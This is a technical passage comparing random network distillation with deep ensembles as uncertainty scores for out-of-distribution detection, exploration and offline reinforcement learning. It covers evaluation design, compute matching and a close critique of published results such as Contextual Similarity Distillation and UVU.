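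Averaging the outputs or features of several networks made the results more stable. With iNaturalist's nature photographs as the OOD set, RankFeat's standard deviation fell from 14 points with one network to 5 points with four. However, Fang and colleagues drew each group of four from the same five networks, so any two different groups shared three networks. Groups with no networks in common would probably vary more.

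A cleaner design trains 25 networks and divides them into five ensembles. The same 25 networks also provide the single-network baseline without extra training. Each repetition of RND needs a new target and a new predictor, because the score depends on both.

### Scores on different scales

The scale of distillation error depends on the target. Multiplying the target's outputs by ten makes every score a hundred times as large if the predictor fits them with the same relative accuracy. Burda and colleagues found that the scale also varied greatly between games and during training, so they divided the exploration bonus by a running standard deviation. In *RLeXplore* (2024), a comparison of exploration bonuses, agents using almost any of the bonuses failed to explore without such normalization.

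The scale of ensemble variance depends on the units of the predictions. An ensemble that predicts house prices has a variance a million times as large in dollars as in thousands of dollars, whereas the variance of a class probability can't exceed 0.25. This dependence on units is consistent with the result that the variance doesn't depend on the labels at infinite width, because that result holds the output scale fixed.

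An example from *Beyond Surprise* (2023) shows why a larger score doesn't always mean better detection. One method gives every step in a game a novelty score of 200, while another gives novel steps 1 and the rest 0. The first method scores novel steps much higher than the second does, but it can't distinguish them from familiar ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the second method's is 1.

AUROC and FPR95 avoid the problem because they depend only on how a score ranks inputs. A rank correlation between the two scores is also useful, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. It should be computed separately for in-distribution inputs and for each OOD set. Suppose a test set is half in-distribution and half OOD, and both scores separate the halves perfectly but rank inputs within each half at random. The Spearman rank correlation over the whole set is 0.75, although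 the scores agree only on which half an input belongs to.

A correlation below 1 doesn't by itself contradict the equivalence proved by Zanger and colleagues. They showed that, for finite ensembles, the two scores have the same distribution at each input. The values can still differ, so sampling noise limits the correlation. Suppose the logarithm of the true variance has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs and the noise is independent from one input to the next. In the infinite-width limit, the log variances of two separately trained five-member ensembles would then have a correlation of only 0.61. The correlation between one of these ensembles and an RND detector with 128 heads would be higher, at 0.77, because the RND score contains less noise. The correlation between two ensembles trained with different seeds is therefore a useful reference point. If RND agrees with an ensemble about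 as well as a second ensemble does, there is little evidence that RND measures something else.

### Baselines

Comparing ensemble variance with the entropy of a single network's predictions shows whether the extra networks were worth training. RND should also be compared with a distance in feature space, which likewise measures how unlike the training data an input is but doesn't need a target or a predictor network.

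Mukhoti and colleagues use a closely related score, the density of the training features. They record the features from the last convolutional layer for every training image and fit a Gaussian to each class. A new input's score is the negative log of its density under the mixture of these Gaussians. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training set. On several benchmarks, including distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, this detector did as well as a deep ensemble.

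The baseline fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. With two older architectures, the feature densities of digit and clothing images overlapped. Mukhoti and colleagues reduced the problem by using a residual network and limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep the features of different inputs apart.

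A weak version of a baseline is easy to beat. The table gives the average near-OOD AUROC from *OpenOOD v1.5* for three single-network detectors. The largest softmax probability is closely related to entropy. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to similar training images in feature space, and the Mahalanobis score is the distance to the known classes.

| Training data | Largest softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
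|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.587 |
| ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.711 | 0.554 |

An RND detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on the CIFAR-100 task would easily beat the Mahalanobis score but fall ten points below the nearest-neighbour score. The comparison also needs the softmax baseline, because it did best on ImageNet.

### Matching the cost

A simple way to measure compute is to count one forward pass through one network as one unit and assume that a backward pass takes two. Training a network on one example then takes three units, so a five-member ensemble uses 15 units per training example and 5 per prediction.

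Training a task network with RND takes seven units of compute per example, three each for the task network and the predictor and one for the frozen target. A prediction takes three units, one for each network. In the table, all networks have the same size and train for the same number of passes through the data.

| System | Per training example | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One network, scored by entropy | 3 | 1 |
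| Three-member ensemble | 9 | 3 |
| Five-member ensemble | 15 | 5 |
| Task network with one RND pair | 7 | 3 |
| Task network with two RND pairs | 11 | 5 |
| Task network with three RND pairs | 15 | 7 |

A five-member ensemble takes as much compute as a task network with two RND pairs at prediction time, or with three pairs during training, so the comparison should state whether it matches prediction or training compute. For a system that handles millions of inputs a day, it should usually match prediction compute. If training compute matters more, the comparison can also match it by training a single RND pair for three times as many passes as the task network, which takes 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 units per training example in total, the same as five members.

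If a classifier has already been trained, adding RND takes 4 units of compute per training example, while adding four more ensemble members takes 12. Storing the target's outputs instead of recomputing them saves almost one of RND's 4 units, provided the training images don't change between passes. If the RND networks are a tenth of the size of the classifier, RND adds only 0.4 units, but the architectures no longer match.

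These units don't account for memory, tuning or the possibility of running networks in parallel. They also leave out the ensemble's more accurate predictions, so a comparison should report task accuracy as well.

The same budget could also go to one larger network. Fang and colleagues compared three DenseNet121 networks with one ResNet-50 with roughly as many parameters as the three combined. With energy as the score, the three smaller networks had the lower FPR95 on iNaturalist, 50% against 57%. For CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, one large network had a lower FPR95 than three small ones, 25% against 66%. Either option can do better, so a single larger network is a sensible third competitor.

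### What happens at the deployment threshold

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its threshold flags 80% of the OOD inputs and 5% of the others. It then flags 80 OOD inputs and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 14% of its 575 flags are correct.

If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the same detector would be right about 800 of the 1,250 inputs it flagged, or 64%. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both settings. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common OOD inputs are.

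For half of the flags to be correct in the original case, the detector can raise at most 80 false alarms among the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, a rate of 0.8%. A comparison for this operator should report how many OOD inputs each detector catches at that rate. Setting such a strict threshold requires a lot of held-out data. With 1,000 held-out inputs, only eight lie above the threshold, so the actual false-alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended. With 10,000, the typical error is about 11% of the intended rate.

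A good OOD detector may still be poor at predicting when the task model is wrong. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that calibration under distribution shift depends on the task model, while OOD detection can succeed without any reference to it. They define calibration as how closely the uncertainty follows the model's performance. They found that methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty with one forward pass detected OOD inputs well but were poorly calibrated under shift. RND on raw inputs may have the same weakness, because it never uses the task model.

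To test whether an uncertainty score helps to avoid errors, one can apply increasing amounts of blur or noise to labelled test images, discard the 20% with the highest scores at each level, and measure the model's accuracy on the rest. If accuracy is no better than after discarding 20% at random, the score doesn't help, even if its AUROC is high.

### Reading a plot of the two scores

A scatter plot of distillation error against ensemble variance shows where the detectors disagree. Logarithmic axes keep the points readable, and lines at the two detectors' thresholds divide the plot into four regions. The table gives the usual interpretation of each region, with examples for a classifier of handwritten digits.

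| Distillation error | Ensemble variance | Usual interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Novel input, unsettled answer | A Devanagari numeral |
| Low | Low | Familiar input, agreed answer | A clearly written 7 |
| High | Low | Novel input, agreed answer | A clear 7 on patterned paper |
| Low | High | Familiar-looking input, unsettled answer | A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 |

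Suppose each threshold allows 5% false alarms and the plot shows 10,000 in-distribution inputs. If the two scores rank these inputs identically, 500 points exceed both thresholds and none exceeds only one. If the scores are independent, about 25 points exceed both thresholds and about 475 exceed each threshold alone. With independent scores, a system that raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold would have a false-alarm rate of almost 10%, so it would need stricter thresholds for a fair comparison with a single score.

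Inputs with high distillation error and low ensemble variance can be harmless, like the 7 on patterned paper, or dangerous, if all the ensemble members agree on a wrong answer. Labelling a sample of these inputs by hand shows which case is more common.

Inputs with low distillation error and high variance also have more than one explanation. The ensemble members may have placed the boundary between 4 and 9 in slightly different positions. With five members, the high variance may also be chance, in which case a second ensemble will often give a low variance for the same input. Or the input may be novel but have a low distillation error because the predictor matches the target there. The nearest-neighbour baseline can help identify these novel inputs, since an input far from all the training images in feature space is probably novel.

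The region where both scores are low should contain most of the in-distribution inputs, but it can also contain OOD inputs that both detectors miss. The letter "I" is one candidate, since it has low ensemble variance and may also have low predictor error. Plotting each known OOD set in its own colour shows how many of its inputs fall in this region. No rule that combines the two alarms can catch those inputs without lowering at least one threshold, which would also cause more false alarms.

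## What direct comparisons have found

Ciosek and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on distillation error, also compared distillation with deep ensembles on computer vision tasks. They concluded in 2020 that distillation against random targets, which they call random priors, beat ensembles at both calibration and OOD detection. In 2025, *Contextual Similarity Distillation* included both RND and deep ensembles as baselines for a third method in a new comparison on images.

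### A test on four image datasets

The test used four collections of small greyscale images: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), digits (MNIST), letters (NotMNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). Detectors trained on one collection had to recognise images from the other three as OOD. A fourth OOD set contained images from the training collection with brightness and contrast randomly changed and patches blacked out.

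The classifiers were small residual networks, and the ensembles had 3 or 15 of them. The RND detector had one target–predictor pair with 256 heads and narrower convolutional layers than the classifiers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four OOD sets, with the standard deviation over ten random seeds. The last column is the paper's own method, contextual similarity distillation (CSD).

| Training data | RND | 3 members | 15 members | CSD |
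|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.889 ± 0.002 | 0.919 ± 0.001 | 0.962 ± 0.007 |
| MNIST | 0.947 ± 0.005 | 0.940 ± 0.002 | 0.953 ± 0.001 | 0.968 ± 0.006 |
| NotMNIST | 0.955 ± 0.008 | 0.924 ± 0.003 | 0.940 ± 0.002 | 0.970 ± 0.004 |
| KMNIST | 0.935 ± 0.012 | 0.939 ± 0.002 | 0.947 ± 0.001 | 0.966 ± 0.007 |
| Average | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.940 | 0.966 |

The three-member ensemble is the fairer comparison on computation, since it runs as many networks per prediction as a classifier with one RND pair, although the two RND networks were smaller here. RND had a higher AUROC than this ensemble on three of the four collections, and its average was 0.021 higher. The 15-member ensemble needs at least five times as much computation per prediction as the classifier with RND. Compared with that ensemble, RND had a higher AUROC on clothing and letters and a lower one on digits and Japanese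 characters, and its average was 0.004 higher.

The ensembles were better classifiers. The average error rate was 3.8% for the single classifier that accompanied RND, 3.1% for the three-member ensemble and 2.8% for the 15-member ensemble. Replacing the 15-member ensemble with one classifier and an RND pair would keep the average AUROC about the same but increase classification errors by roughly a third.

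Both scores did much better than the other baselines. Monte Carlo dropout had an average AUROC of 0.857, and two approximate Bayesian networks had 0.832 and 0.814.

### How firm the result is

RND's lead of 0.004 over the 15-member ensemble comes entirely from the clothing task. Without that task, the averages are 0.9455 for RND and 0.9468 for the ensemble. The paper also chose the learning rates on the clothing task, picking the values that gave the best AUROC against the other collections. For the ensemble, it chose one learning rate from seven candidates. For RND, it chose that rate and then a second one for the predictor, also from seven candidates. RND's advantage on clothing may therefore reflect tuning, although clothing images could also suit RND for some other reason.

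The altered images may also have helped RND. Ensemble members that have learned to ignore brightness may agree about a shirt that is darker than usual, while RND still detects the change. The published averages don't separate the four OOD sets, but a lead of 0.08 on the altered images and ties on the other three would be enough to give RND its average lead of 0.020 on clothing.

A larger uncertainty is that the paper doesn't state whether the ensemble's score was variance, mutual information or predictive entropy. In the ImageNet experiment by Xia and Bouganis, predictive entropy had an AUROC 0.047 higher than mutual information for the same five networks. That difference is more than ten times RND's average lead over the 15-member ensemble, and is also larger than RND's lead over the three-member ensemble.

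The paper also reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which helps to locate the difference. The curve plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of OOD inputs caught, and its area depends strongly on the inputs with the highest scores. One can also calculate AUPR with familiar inputs as the class to detect, which makes the lowest scores matter most.

| Average AUPR | RND | 3 members | 15 members |
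|---|---|---|---|
| Finding OOD inputs | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| Finding in-distribution inputs | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.947 |

RND was better than the 15-member ensemble at finding OOD inputs but worse at finding familiar ones, even on MNIST, where the ensemble had the higher AUROC. This suggests that the ensemble gave some familiar images very high scores, possibly because they were ambiguous, and that RND gave some OOD images very low scores, possibly because its predictor happened to match its target on them. The paper didn't examine individual images, so this explanation is a guess. Viewing each detector's highest-scoring familiar images and lowest-scoring OOD images would be an easy way to check it.

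The reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with the described training. The classifiers reportedly trained on images flipped at random, both horizontally and vertically. A 6 flipped both ways is upside down and often looks like a 9. If each flip was applied half the time, a quarter of the 6s in training would be upside down but still labeled 6. Yet the 15-member ensemble had a test accuracy of 99.97% on MNIST, or about three errors in 10,000 digits. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check how the flips were applied, because members that confused 6 with 9 would disagree about familiar digits, which would lower the ensemble's AUROC.

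The test also lacked some of the controls described in the previous section. It had no near-OOD set, and its four collections differ in ways that a very simple detector could pick up, such as the amount of ink on the page. The test didn't include the entropy of a single classifier or a distance in feature space as baselines, so it can't show whether the extra networks in RND or an ensemble were worthwhile. The classifier that accompanied RND could have supplied both baselines with almost no additional computation.

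### What the result implies for the theory

In the infinite-width limit, an RND score from 256 heads is as precise as the variance of 257 ensemble members. RND did worse than the 15-member ensemble on two collections, although it should have matched or beaten the ensemble on every collection if the limit described these networks and the ensemble's score was its variance.

An AUROC based on 257 members should also hardly change between sets of seeds, but the standard deviation of RND's AUROC was five to eleven times that of the 15-member ensemble, and larger than that of the three-member one. On Japanese characters, the 15-member ensemble is better on average, but about one RND detector in six would beat it if the AUROCs follow a normal distribution.

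A likely cause is that the 256 heads share hidden layers, so their errors are correlated. The experiment used only single target–predictor pairs, so it does not show how much a second or third pair would help.

The test didn't meet the theorem's conditions because the RND networks were narrower than the ensemble members, the predictor had one more hidden layer than the target, and the classifiers could learn features from the labels. Its results show how an ordinary RND detector performs, and they don't contradict what Zanger and colleagues proved about infinitely wide, matching networks.

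### Predicting ensemble variance with one model

CSD had the highest AUROC on all four collections. It starts from the regression problem described earlier, in which each training input's label is its kernel value with the test input. The ensemble variance is the test input's kernel value with itself minus the fitted prediction. Solving this problem separately for every test input would take far too long.

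CSD therefore trains one model that takes two images, a training image and a second image, called the context, that stands in for the test input. One branch of the model turns the training image into a list of features, and another turns the context into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both branches so that the inner product of the two lists matches the kernel value of the two images. To save computation, the paper approximates the kernel by its last-layer part, which is the inner product of a frozen random network's final hidden features for the two images.

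At test time, the model receives the new image paired with itself. If the random features are scaled so that every image has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the score is 1 minus the model's output. An output of 0.97 for a familiar image would give a score of 0.03, and an output of 0.60 for an unfamiliar image would give 0.40.

CSD thus resembles RND more than its derivation suggests. A frozen random network supplies the target that the trained model has to imitate, and the score is what the model fails to reproduce. The objection that a predictor could learn to copy its target also applies to CSD. If both branches learned to reproduce the random features on every image, the inner product would always be correct and every score would be zero.

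#### What CSD can do with unlabelled images

The context images need no labels and don't have to come from the training set. The table shows the average AUROC for three choices.

| Context images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Training images | 0.966 |
| Altered training images | 0.982 |
| Images from the OOD test distribution | 0.986 |

An RND predictor can't use OOD images in this way, because training on them would lower its prediction error on them and make them score as in-distribution. In CSD, the OOD images pass only through the context branch during training. The other branch receives only in-distribution training images, so the model can learn how a new image relates to the training data without treating it as part of that data.

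The result in the last row depends on already having samples of the inputs that the detector should catch, so it isn't comparable with the results for RND and ensembles. The method in the middle row also had an advantage, because the alterations included random changes in brightness and contrast, two of the three changes that the paper used to produce its fourth OOD set.

#### Whether it really predicts the variance

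CSD approximates the variance of an ensemble with unlimited members, yet its average AUROC for detecting OOD images was 0.026 higher than that of a 15-member ensemble. Sampling noise, which CSD avoids, is unlikely to explain this gap, because going from 3 to 15 members removes most of the noise and raised the ensemble's average AUROC by only 0.017.

CSD more likely measures something different. The last-layer kernel describes networks in which training changes only the last layer, whereas training changed every layer of the 15 classifiers. The paper compares CSD with a real ensemble of 100 networks on a two-dimensional toy problem, and plots of the two variances look alike. On images, it compares only how well the two methods detect out-of-distribution inputs. CSD's high AUROC is a reason to consider it as a detector, but only weak evidence that it predicts how an ordinary ensemble would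 behave.

The method reappears in Zanger's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with the same table of average results. Zanger acknowledges several approximations. For the theory to hold exactly, training on one context would have to leave the others unaffected, but a model with that property couldn't generalize to new contexts. Using a single model therefore involves some interference between contexts.

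### Exploration in a maze

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* also compared the scores as exploration bonuses in a three-dimensional maze from the video game environment VizDoom. The agent saw the maze in first person and had to find a goal, which gave the only positive reward. The task had three versions, which differed in how far from the goal the agent started. The comparison used ten seeds per method.

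CSD was the only method tested that found the goal in every version and with every seed. RND came second, ahead of a bootstrapped ensemble of ten value estimates. Each ensemble member predicts the total reward the agent can still expect, and the agent explores by following different members in turn.

The result favours RND, but the agents differed in more than their uncertainty scores. In the original version of the experiment, the agents with RND and CSD learned to predict a probability distribution of future rewards, while the bootstrapped ensemble learned only the average. Predicting the distribution can by itself make an agent learn better. The tuning, a full grid search on one version of the maze, was also very uneven. It covered 216 combinations for RND (six values each for the agent's learning rate, the predictor's learning rate and the size of the bonus) and 18 for the bootstrapped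 ensemble (six learning rates and three sizes of the added random functions).

The thesis describes a somewhat different set-up, with a simpler base agent and a small constant penalty until the agent reaches the goal. Zanger reports the same ranking there, with CSD the only method to succeed in every run and RND the best of the rest. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one choice of base agent.

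A maze also tests a detector only indirectly, because a method that ranks states perfectly by novelty can still fail if its exploration bonus fades before the agent reaches the goal.

### Penalizing unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. The main danger is that it may greatly overestimate the result of an action the record doesn't contain, and it can't try the action to correct the mistake. Many methods therefore penalize unfamiliar actions by subtracting the uncertainty score that exploration methods add as a bonus.

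Rezaeifar and colleagues (2022) reported the first results for RND in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. They found that its error did not separate the recorded actions well enough from other actions, so they used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the penalty instead.

Nikulin and colleagues (2023) reached a different diagnosis in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They argued that RND could distinguish the actions, but that the agent couldn't find the ones with a low penalty because of how the networks combined the state with the action.

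A score can detect out-of-distribution actions well but work poorly as a penalty. Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1 and the dataset contains only actions near 0.3. The distillation error might look like this.

| Action | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation error | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.5 separates the recorded action from the other four, so the AUROC is 1. But the agent adjusts its action in small steps that reduce the penalty. If it starts at −1.0, it moves to −0.7 and stays there, because any small step from there increases the penalty. A smoother curve with the same AUROC would lead it to 0.3.

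The remedy was feature-wise linear modulation, which uses one input to scale and shift the features computed from the other. With this change, the agents did about as well as ensemble-based methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, and much better than other ensemble-free methods.

The dispute has limited relevance when the score is only used to flag unusual inputs. A detector scores the inputs it receives and never searches for one with a low score, so how the score varies between those inputs doesn't matter. A system that plans its actions by minimizing the score does run such a search. A high AUROC on stored examples is then not enough, and the developer should also test which inputs the search reaches.

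The comparison measures how much reward the agents earn, not how well the scores detect unfamiliar actions. Reward also depends on the learning algorithm and the size of the penalty. An agent with a slightly worse detector could earn just as much if its penalty suited the task, so equal rewards don't show that the scores detect unfamiliar actions equally well.

### Uncertainty about later steps

The two scores also differ in reinforcement learning, where RND scores only the current state and action, while the variance of an ensemble of value estimates reflects uncertainty about everything expected to follow, because each member predicts the total future reward. If a familiar state and action lead to unfamiliar states, the members' predictions should differ while the distillation error stays low.

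*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) adapts RND to measure this longer-term uncertainty. Its method, UVU, keeps RND's two networks but changes the training signal.

1. The target assigns a random value to every pair of state and action.
2. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes an artificial reward: the target's value for the current pair, minus a discount factor times its value for the next pair.
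3. The trained network learns to predict the discounted sum of these artificial rewards, just as an ordinary agent learns to predict real ones.
4. The score is the squared difference between the trained network and the target.

The artificial rewards are built so that the target's own values are the correct answer. If the data cover everything the agent will do, the trained network must learn those values and the score is zero. Otherwise, other values also fit the data.

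Suppose an agent took action *a* in a row of recorded states, and the discount factor is 0.7. We want the uncertainty of a new policy, a rule that chooses *a* in states 1 and 2 but an untried action *b* in state 3. For *b* in state 3, the target's value is 0.9 and the trained network still has its starting value of −0.5, so the error is −1.4. In state 2, the network is trained to predict the artificial reward plus 0.7 times its own value for *b* in state 3, so its error is 0.7 times −1.4, or −0.98. The error in state 1 is 0.7 times that, or about −0.69.

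| State and action | Squared error, RND | Squared error, UVU |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action *a* | 0 | 0.47 |
| State 2, action *a* | 0 | 0.96 |
| State 3, action *b* | 1.96 | 1.96 |

RND gives no warning until the agent is about to take the untried action, while UVU already gives a weaker warning two steps earlier. If the discount factor is zero, the artificial reward equals the target's value, and UVU becomes ordinary RND.

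If every member of an ensemble starts with random values of variance 1 and learns from the same record, the same calculation gives an ensemble variance of 1 for *b* in state 3, 0.49 in state 2 and 0.24 in state 1. The expected squared errors of UVU are twice these variances, the same factor as for ordinary RND. Zanger and colleagues prove that UVU's errors and the ensemble variance are also equivalent for neural networks of infinite width.

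They first compared the two in a chain of states like this one, using an ensemble of 128 value networks and a single UVU model with 128 heads. The policies ranged from never taking the untried action to always taking it. Both methods gave high uncertainty at the start of the chain, where the agent still had many chances to take the untried action. Both gave low uncertainty near the end and for policies that stayed with the recorded action.

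The main test of universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) used small grid worlds with several tasks. The agents learned from fixed data that didn't prepare them for every task, and to get the highest score they had to refuse the tasks they couldn't perform. UVU did about as well as large ensembles and needed much less computation.

This is close to how many people would use an OOD detector, since the system declines to act when it is too uncertain. The success of UVU shows that one trained network and one frozen network can replace a large ensemble when their training problem has the same structure as the ensemble's, but this result doesn't carry over to plain RND. A developer who adds ordinary RND to an agent gets only what the first column of the table describes. The developer can try to use a separate model to pass RND's errors back from later states to earlier ones, but the resulting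 estimates may be far too high, or too low if that model is inaccurate.

### The results side by side

The table lists the comparisons in the order in which they appeared.

| Comparison | Measure | Opponent | Result for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues, vision tasks | Calibration and OOD detection | Deep ensembles | Better |
| Nikulin and colleagues, offline control | Reward | Ensemble-based agents | Similar, after a change to the networks |
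| *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, images | AUROC | 3 members | Better on three of four datasets |
| The same | AUROC | 15 members | Better on two, worse on two |
| The same, maze | Reaching the goal | Ten value estimates | Better |
| Zanger and colleagues, grid worlds | Reward when agents may refuse tasks | Large value ensembles | Similar, for UVU rather than RND |

Ensemble size accounts for some of the pattern. In the image test, the same RND detector clearly outperformed a three-member ensemble on average and roughly matched a fifteen-member one. On digits and Japanese characters alone, it did worse than the larger ensemble, so a study's choice of ensemble size and datasets can change which method appears better.

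The comparison also depends on how the OOD data differ from the training data. The image test used OOD sets that look very different from the training data, which suits a score that responds to appearance. None of these results shows how RND compares with an ensemble on unfamiliar images that look broadly like the familiar ones, such as a new dog breed or a new type of tumour.

In the control tasks, a value ensemble estimates uncertainty about the consequences of an action, while RND estimates how new a situation is. RND can still perform better, as it did in the maze, because seeking out new situations is often a good way to explore. It is less suited to deciding whether an agent should begin a long task, so the grid-world test needed a modified method.

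Ciosek and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues, and the UVU researchers were each proposing a form of distillation that needs less compute than an ensemble, which gave them a reason to favour distillation in their tests. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* proposes a method that competes with both RND and ensembles, so there was less reason to favour RND. But it gave RND the same search over settings as its own method, and that search was twice as long as the ensemble's on images and twelve times as long in the maze.
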